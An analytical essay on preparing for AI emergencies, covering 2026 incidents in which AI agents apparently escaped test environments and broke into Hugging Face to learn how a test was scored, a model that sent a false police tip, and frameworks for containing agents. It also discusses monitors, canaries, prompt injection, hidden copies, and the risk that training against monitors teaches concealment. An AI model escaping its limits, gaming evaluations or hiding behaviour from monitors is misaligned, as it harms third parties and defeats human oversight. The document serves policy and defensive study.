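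OpenAI had come fairly close in its 2025 framework, which put "undermining safeguards" on a secondary list of subjects to study, with no threshold or duty attached. Cybersecurity was on the main list. A company can find out whether a model has reached a hacking threshold only by letting it try to hack something, so the main list probably helped to bring about the test from which the agents escaped. Testing is still worthwhile, because an untested model might do the same thing after its release, but a company that adds an entry to such a list should also ask what could go wrong while testing for it.

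Naming the risk had led to some protection. Developers isolated their test environments because they knew that a hacking agent could do damage outside them. Both the isolation and the detection failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the incidents by calling for real-time oversight and warning that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough.

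The EU code made little visible difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed it and Meta had refused to in 2025, but all four had agents escape. Four companies are too few to show that the code has no effect. The European Commission's power to fine developers was not due to begin until August 2026, so in July the signatories had obligations under the code but faced no penalty for breaking them.

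### What followed the breaches

Most of the visible action came after the attack. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules. TechRadar reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said rules on reporting AI incidents would probably be added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's defences. According to an opinion article in PoliticsHome, American lawmakers were considering powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. By 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was planning to raise AI during Britain's G20 presidency, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

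Loss of control had been on official lists for almost three years, but incident reporting became likely within months of a real incident. This resembles South Korea after MERS and Louisiana after Hurricane Ivan, where a smaller disaster prompted governments to take steps that scenarios had not prompted.

Still, naming the risks earlier had helped Britain prepare. The government set up what is now the AI Security Institute around the time of the 2023 summit, largely because of worries like those in its discussion paper. When the breaches came, Britain already had staff who knew how to test advanced models. Their usefulness depends on access to the models, however. TechRadar reports that in September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British testers until American laboratories had tested them, and that the British government then worked with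 the White House to keep its access.

One later decision is harder to attribute to either earlier warnings or the events of July. At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plans for a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, had decreased, according to ITPro's *AI risk decoded*. Researchers had raised this concern well before July, and OpenAI could not have noticed the decline without a way to measure it. But OpenAI had just had to notify more than 100 organisations, and it probably took the measurement more seriously than it would have a year earlier.

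The familiar scenario remains a concern despite the breaches. In November the NCSC warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and said China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. Such an attack may well be the greater danger. Defences against it, such as finding and repairing weak software, would also help against agents that nobody has directed.

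### Do catastrophe lists distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about who gets a job or a loan. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more.

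This is good evidence about public opinion, at least after brief exposure to a few headlines. It is weak evidence about governments, because people can worry about two risks at once, but officials who spend time and money on one have less for the other. There are signs of displacement in official work. Bengio and colleagues left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition of their assessment had covered. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

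Neither change proves that catastrophe lists crowd out other work. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed their scope partly to complement a United Nations panel that deals with the broader effects. Governments had their own political reasons to prefer talking about security. A fair test would track spending and staffing. If a regulator's work on biased hiring software shrank while its catastrophe work grew and its total budget stayed the same, critics would have a much stronger case than any survey could provide.

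### GPT-2 and the cry-wolf charge

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity, and sceptics still bring up the episode when an AI company warns about its own product.

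Events that year allow a rough comparison, like the one Italy provided for the Y2K problem. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. No wave of fake news followed. OpenAI's caution therefore probably prevented little harm in the remaining three months, although far fewer people knew about the copy than about the original.

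OpenAI was right about the type of harm, but it arrived several years later, with better and cheaper models. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is. Someone in 2019 could have been right about OpenAI's model but wrong to conclude that such warnings were empty. It is unknown whether many people drew that conclusion, because nobody measured trust in AI warnings before and after, as researchers have tried to do for tornado warnings.

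Warnings of extinction are even harder to check. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Someone who starts out thinking the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 1% should still give the higher figure a 48% probability after ten years without extinction (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99)). Those ten years would be almost no evidence against Hubinger's estimate, but many people would conclude that his warning was a false alarm.

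Headlines make this worse. In the passages that NDTV quotes, the Turing Institute sees a "realistic possibility" that AI will exceed human abilities at almost all important mental tasks within five years, and says separately that human control *could* disappear if such systems outpace the organisations that use them. NDTV's headline combines the two claims into a loss of control within five years. Headlines treated British planning figures for swine flu the same way in 2009.

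Some scepticism is poorly founded too. A columnist for UnHerd (2026) doubts the extinction warnings because humanity has survived earthquakes, plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. None of those involved a more capable AI system, so surviving them is weak evidence either way. Mark Molyneux of the software company Commvault makes a better point in ITPro, that physical barriers stand between an AI system's instruction and, for example, the launch of a nuclear weapon, a claim that can be checked for each barrier.

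### Crediting safeguards that worked

Safeguards against biological misuse are a clear case of the preparedness paradox. If nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon, the models may never have been good enough to help, nobody may have tried, or the safeguards may have worked. Developers could partly separate these explanations by giving novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and letting some use a model and others only the internet. If both groups did equally well, the safeguards had little to prevent.

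Hacking leaves more evidence, but much of it is lopsided because the public hears about AI agents that escape and not about failed attempts, which only the company knows about. TechRadar reports that two British pilot programmes using AI have found and repaired more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. That is a real achievement, though nobody knows how many of those weaknesses an attacker would have used.

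Developers could correct the imbalance by recording every attempt an agent makes to leave its test environment. Suppose a company logs 500 attempts in a year and its barriers stop 495. The public will know about the five that succeeded, but the company will also know that its barriers stopped 99% of attempts, and it can use next year's log to check whether a new barrier helped. If the British reporting rules cover only successful breaches, officials will be able to count the failures but won't learn how often the safeguards work.

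## Preparing for AI emergencies by function or by scenario

Few published catastrophe scenarios had closely described an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Planners can prepare for the next such surprise as they do for floods and epidemics, either by building functions that many AI emergencies would require or by writing a separate response for each type of catastrophe. American agencies have mostly chosen functions, while several researchers have started from scenarios, but each group has borrowed from the other.

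### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

The functional approach goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for building AI into "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). This would let responders use procedures they already know. On 16 October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that take a similar approach. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

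The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and thereby breaks the limits its operator set or weakens human oversight. An agent could cause one by moving a machine, contacting outsiders or spending money without permission. The definition does not specify a catastrophe or a minimum amount of harm. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but could foreseeably have become one.

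The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Suppose a developer wants to test how well an agent can hack. To prepare, engineers run it on disposable machines, give it only the access the task needs, and route its traffic through a gateway that allows a short list of addresses. They design these controls assuming that agents will often find mistakes in them. Staff agree on how to score the severity of an incident and practise their response. During the test, monitors watch the agent's reasoning and output as well as the machine and network it uses. Engineers also plant canaries, decoys that only an agent outside its limits would touch.

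The National Law Review describes how to respond if the agent gets out. The system shuts it down automatically and pauses similar agents. Staff cancel any passwords the agent obtained, look for hidden ways back in, and keep the logs and a copy of the model for investigators. Before restarting, they rebuild from known clean versions and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They also notify the organisations the agent affected, make any report the law requires, and share what they can with the government and the public.

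Staff can do most of this without knowing why the agent misbehaved. Similarly, the nuclear procedures that followed Three Mile Island have operators restore cooling even if they cannot identify the accident. The agencies took much of the content from existing guidance on cyber attacks, so many companies already employ people who know how to do these things.

For incidents that happen while a model is still in training, the agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour involved nor make it harder to detect later. This recommendation has no real equivalent in other emergencies, because the developer's reaction can change how the model behaves. Engineers who simply train the model never to set off the monitor may teach it to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

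The practices still depend on scenarios, since developers are supposed to write a policy with responses to "defined scenarios" and to run drills.

### Criticism of the American practices

The definition names no catastrophe, but whether an event meets it depends on the cause. A criminal can hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, a trick called prompt injection. If the agent obeys them and transfers money, the agencies treat the transfer as instructed and do not count it as a control incident, but they do count the same transfer if the agent makes it on its own initiative. The owner loses the same amount either way, and staff may need a long time to find out which happened.

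TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. The exclusion matters more for reporting and statistics than for the first hour of a response. Guidance on cyber attacks already covers the version involving a criminal, and responders would stop the agent in much the same way in either case.

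The executive's main criticism is that the practices do little for victims. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party. Those outside parties were not training or testing agents at the time, so the document was not mainly for them. The agencies tell developers to notify victims and give them a way to get in touch, but a hospital with a stray agent in its records system also needs to know what to do itself. The executive recommends that organisations keep logs where an agent cannot alter them and give every agent its own short-lived credentials. A security company has an interest in such advice, but it is sensible, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

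### Frameworks for loss of control

Other researchers have started from worst-case scenarios. In 2025 Somani and colleagues at RAND proposed a framework for emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with potentially catastrophic consequences. They emphasised organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties who would have to respond, measures that emergency managers would recognise even though the scenario is unfamiliar.

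In November 2025, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a playbook for policymakers. They found that definitions of loss of control differed too much to guide action. A bill in the US Senate, for instance, would count any system that operates beyond its intended scope, while other definitions require that nobody can regain control. They feared that officials who apply the term to minor events will seem alarmist, and that people will then dismiss the serious danger as speculation.

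They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and how hard the harm would be to stop, and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. A "strict" one is permanent, as human extinction would be. The July attack would probably be a deviation. The scales are crude because the researchers used economic impact as a stand-in for both, and they caution that the boundaries are not exact.

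Stix and colleagues give practical advice that does not depend on guessing which scenario will happen. Researchers do not yet understand well which abilities or tendencies in a model lead to loss of control, so the advice concentrates on where people use a system, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. Suppose a water company uses an agent to schedule maintenance. The agent needs to read the sensors but not to open valves. If it can only read the sensors, no hidden goal, ordinary bug or criminal can make it flood a street. The American agencies recommend the same restriction for the same reason.

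Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the strongest case for planning by type. He uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so governments can only act beforehand, for example by making sure that people can physically shut down power supplies. If it is extremely costly, he thinks the response should depend on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

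An adversarial system works against human control and adapts to what responders do. Gruetzemacher wants officials to plan a series of escalating steps against it and agree in advance on who can authorise each one. Responders must remove the threat before they lift restrictions, because hidden copies of the system could start up again. An accidental loss of control involves no opponent and might come from many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. It should stop once someone breaks the connection between them. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that are quick to reset, like a halt in stock trading or the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

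His distinction is sound in principle, but responders can use it in a crisis only if they can tell the two types apart in time, and his framework excludes detection and verification. He also admits that the types can overlap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in deliberately, which looks adversarial. But they seem to have done so to learn how a test was scored, and they acted in large numbers without anyone having planned it, which looks accidental. Responders may restart too early if they mistake an adversary for an accident, and could shut down networks unnecessarily if they make the opposite mistake. It seems safer to trip the circuit breaker whatever the cause and look for hidden copies before resetting it, which is close to what the American agencies recommend.

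The distinction may be more useful for deciding who can order each step. The cost-loss rule shows why some steps can be automatic. If pausing a group of agents costs £10,000 and would avoid £1 million of harm, a computer should do it whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. False alarms would be common, but each would cost only about £10,000. If shutting down a country's networks costs £10 billion and would avoid £100 billion of harm, the chance has to exceed 10%, and a mistaken shutdown would do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher's highest class of response includes cutting off power even if the side effects are catastrophic. Nobody should automate that decision, and the officials who make it would need far better evidence than a monitor's alarm.

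### China's emergency system

China has placed AI within its general emergency management system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Under Chinese law, officials handle any emergency in four phases: they try to prevent it and prepare for it, watch for early signs, respond and rescue people, and rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance that applies these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

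This is a functional plan with a supplement for one hazard. It also puts AI on the main list of emergencies, whereas British officials have classed it as a chronic risk. Being listed does not show that any province could deal with an escaped agent, and Zhang and colleagues think preparedness is still underdeveloped. They point out that Chinese rules mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds, as many Western companies already do.

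Zhang and colleagues use "preparedness" mostly to mean prevention. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Their measures would strengthen the first two phases and leave the response to the existing system. That may be adequate for an epidemic or a power cut, which the system already has people trained to handle, but it does not give responders a way to contain an AI agent.

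### Five scenarios and four functions

How much AI emergencies have in common depends on which ones planners have in mind. The table gives rough judgements about who would carry out each of four functions, and how, in five scenarios. In the fourth scenario, a model that thousands of organisations rely on stops working or starts giving wrong answers. In the fifth, people gradually stop checking what AI systems decide.

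| Scenario | Detection | Authority to shut down | Public communication | Service continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided pathogen release | Doctors and public health laboratories | Can cut off the culprit's access, but cannot stop the disease | Health advice, as in any epidemic | Hospital beds and cover for sick staff |
| AI-run attack on utilities | Control-room staff and cyber agencies | Utility isolates its network, but the attacker's model may be out of reach | Which services are off, and safety advice | Generators, water deliveries, manual control |
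| Agent acting outside its limits | Developer's monitors or the victim's logs | Developer stops the agent and cancels its access | Notice to affected organisations, then the public | Needed if the agent or the shutdown disrupts a service |
| Failure of a widely used model | Customers and the provider | Provider restores an older version; switching off may add to the disruption | Which answers to distrust, and since when | Second supplier, or staff working by hand |
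| Gradual loss of human oversight | Audits over several years | Legal power may exist, but using it would stop services | No urgent instruction to give | Staff who can still do the work |

Service continuity is useful in the widest range of emergencies. A hospital that can run for three days without its computers can cope with a power cut or a faulty model. Continuity also makes shutdown easier, because the hospital can keep running if it has to switch off a model that an agent is misusing. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that national leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

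Public communication is shared almost as widely, because the same press office and alert system can serve the first four scenarios with different messages. Detection is the least shared, because the warning signs differ between scenarios. For example, a monitor that reads an AI agent's output will not detect a cluster of fevers.

The authority to shut down AI systems is less useful than its prominence in public debate suggests. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta told Infosecurity Magazine that everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue agents. Such a button would directly end only one of the five emergencies in the table. It is still worth having because that emergency has happened repeatedly, but a government that concentrated on shutdown authority would be poorly prepared for the other four.

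Existing functions cover the pathogen release so well that it hardly needs an AI emergency plan. AI matters before the release, when safeguards might stop the culprit, and later if investigators need the developer's records. In between, the response is the same as for any new disease, including the specific supplies that disease requires.

Gradual loss of oversight fits emergency planning badly because it has no clear start, so nobody knows when to declare an emergency or begin response and recovery. Gruetzemacher counts dependence on AI as a form of accidental loss of control, for which he recommends circuit breakers. American stock exchanges halt trading when a leading share index falls 7% in a day, but there is no comparable threshold for slow dependence, and disconnecting the AI would stop services that people had come to need.

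Slower measures would better suit a gradual loss of human oversight. A regulator could measure each year what share of an agency's AI decisions a person had really reviewed. If the share fell from 60% to 20% over five years, no single year would look like a crisis, but a legal minimum of 40% would force a response halfway through. Regulators could also require agencies to work without the system for one day a year to check whether staff could still do the work themselves.

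### British measures of October 2026

Britain is trying to build both general and specialised functions. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced that the government would use advanced AI to strengthen its cyber defences and set up a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. It would also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services better. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy will work out together how to contain major incidents involving AI agents.

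The cyber defences are a good example of a shared function. The government's monitoring service has already cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, which helps against criminals and hostile states as well as stray AI agents. The specialist team is for cases that ordinary responders could not handle.

Critics doubted how much of this would happen. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even incident reporting was still under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services.

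Her last point is the most serious. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the bill as it stood by the start of December would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would cover data centres and IT providers. A hospital can report that someone broke into its system, but it may not be able to tell whether an AI agent did it or whose agent it was. It cannot report near misses, because an agent stopped by the developer's own barriers never reaches the hospital. If ministers want to learn from near misses, as Narayan has said, the reports will have to come from developers.

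The government may soon have more to respond to. According to ITPro, attackers used AI in a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may be because organisations are paying more attention, but the government is unlikely to have much time to set up the specialist team before the country needs it.

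### Too fast or too new

A common objection to borrowing from existing emergency management is that AI incidents may be over before people can react. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this worry, and that NIST concluded response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces that the agency will update its main guidance on responding to cyber incidents.

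Speed is a good reason to make the first step automatic, but the incidents of 2026 exposed a different weakness, which was that people took months to discover or disclose what the agents had probably done within hours. According to the TechRadar article, nobody noticed for 72 days that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one.

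Reporting deadlines do little about such delays because they don't help until the developer has noticed a problem. Zhang and colleagues list several deadlines, including 24 hours in California when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours in New York, and two days under the EU code for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Neal Swaelens of the security company Manifold made this argument about the British plans in Infosecurity Magazine and called for companies to watch what agents do as they run.

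Some differences between AI and older emergencies affect how responders carry out a function. When an ordinary computer is infected, responders can often contain the problem by disconnecting it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this may fail with an agent that uses many connected services. If an agent runs on a company's cloud account and holds passwords for its email, code and payments, disconnecting an employee's laptop won't stop it. Responders have to cancel all its permissions, so they need a record of them. The function is still containment, but a team trained only on infected computers would do it badly.

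Workshop participants also warned that AI systems may behave differently each time, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Engineers can still follow the American advice to replay an incident before restarting by running the recorded actions against the new barrier, even if the model would now choose other actions. A successful replay shows only that the barrier stops that sequence, so they should also let other agents look for new ways around it.

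Rapid change in AI makes detailed scenarios go out of date faster than functions. According to ITPro, the AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February in less than five. At a doubling time of five months, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so a scenario that assumes an agent can work alone for two hours would be badly out of date by the next annual review. A function such as cancelling an agent's permissions would still be useful, though staff would have to do it faster.

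Exercises have had to change for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that in 2024 CISA gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to rehearse responding to threats to the security of an AI system, or to other systems and information connected with it. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists victim as only one of the roles AI can play, and by July 2026 AI agents were the attackers. The 2024 drill may have taught participants whom to call, which would have been useful in July, but practice in protecting an AI system is poor preparation for stopping one. Participants in the 2026 workshop recommended tabletop exercises on agent failures. In an unannounced drill, a tester could also move an agent outside its limits and time how long the monitors take to notice, which would measure the weakness that the delays exposed.

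### Paying for specialised functions

A general plan can also leave a specialised need unfunded. Suppose an official ranks functions by how many scenarios in the table each would help with. Service continuity comes first, and monitoring AI agents comes near the bottom because it helps mainly with one scenario. But agents have exceeded their limits many times, while some of the other scenarios may not happen for decades.

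Ranking measures by how many scenarios they help in can favour the less valuable one, because it ignores how often each scenario happens. If continuity measures would save £200 million in each of four emergencies, and each has a 1% chance of happening in a year, they are worth £8 million a year. If monitoring would save £2 million in each incident and there are ten incidents a year, it is worth £20 million a year.

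This calculation does not help with specialised needs that are both rare and severe. Checking that an adversarial system has left no hidden copies is vital in Gruetzemacher's worst manageable cases and of little use in most others. Nobody has a reliable probability for those cases, so this skill would rarely be funded ahead of generators or fire engines. Governments can protect it by setting aside a fixed amount for a small national team that every organisation can call on, as they do for bomb disposal. Britain could start with the AI Security Institute, whose more than 100 technical specialists already examine advanced models. People with those skills would be difficult to recruit and train after an emergency had begun.
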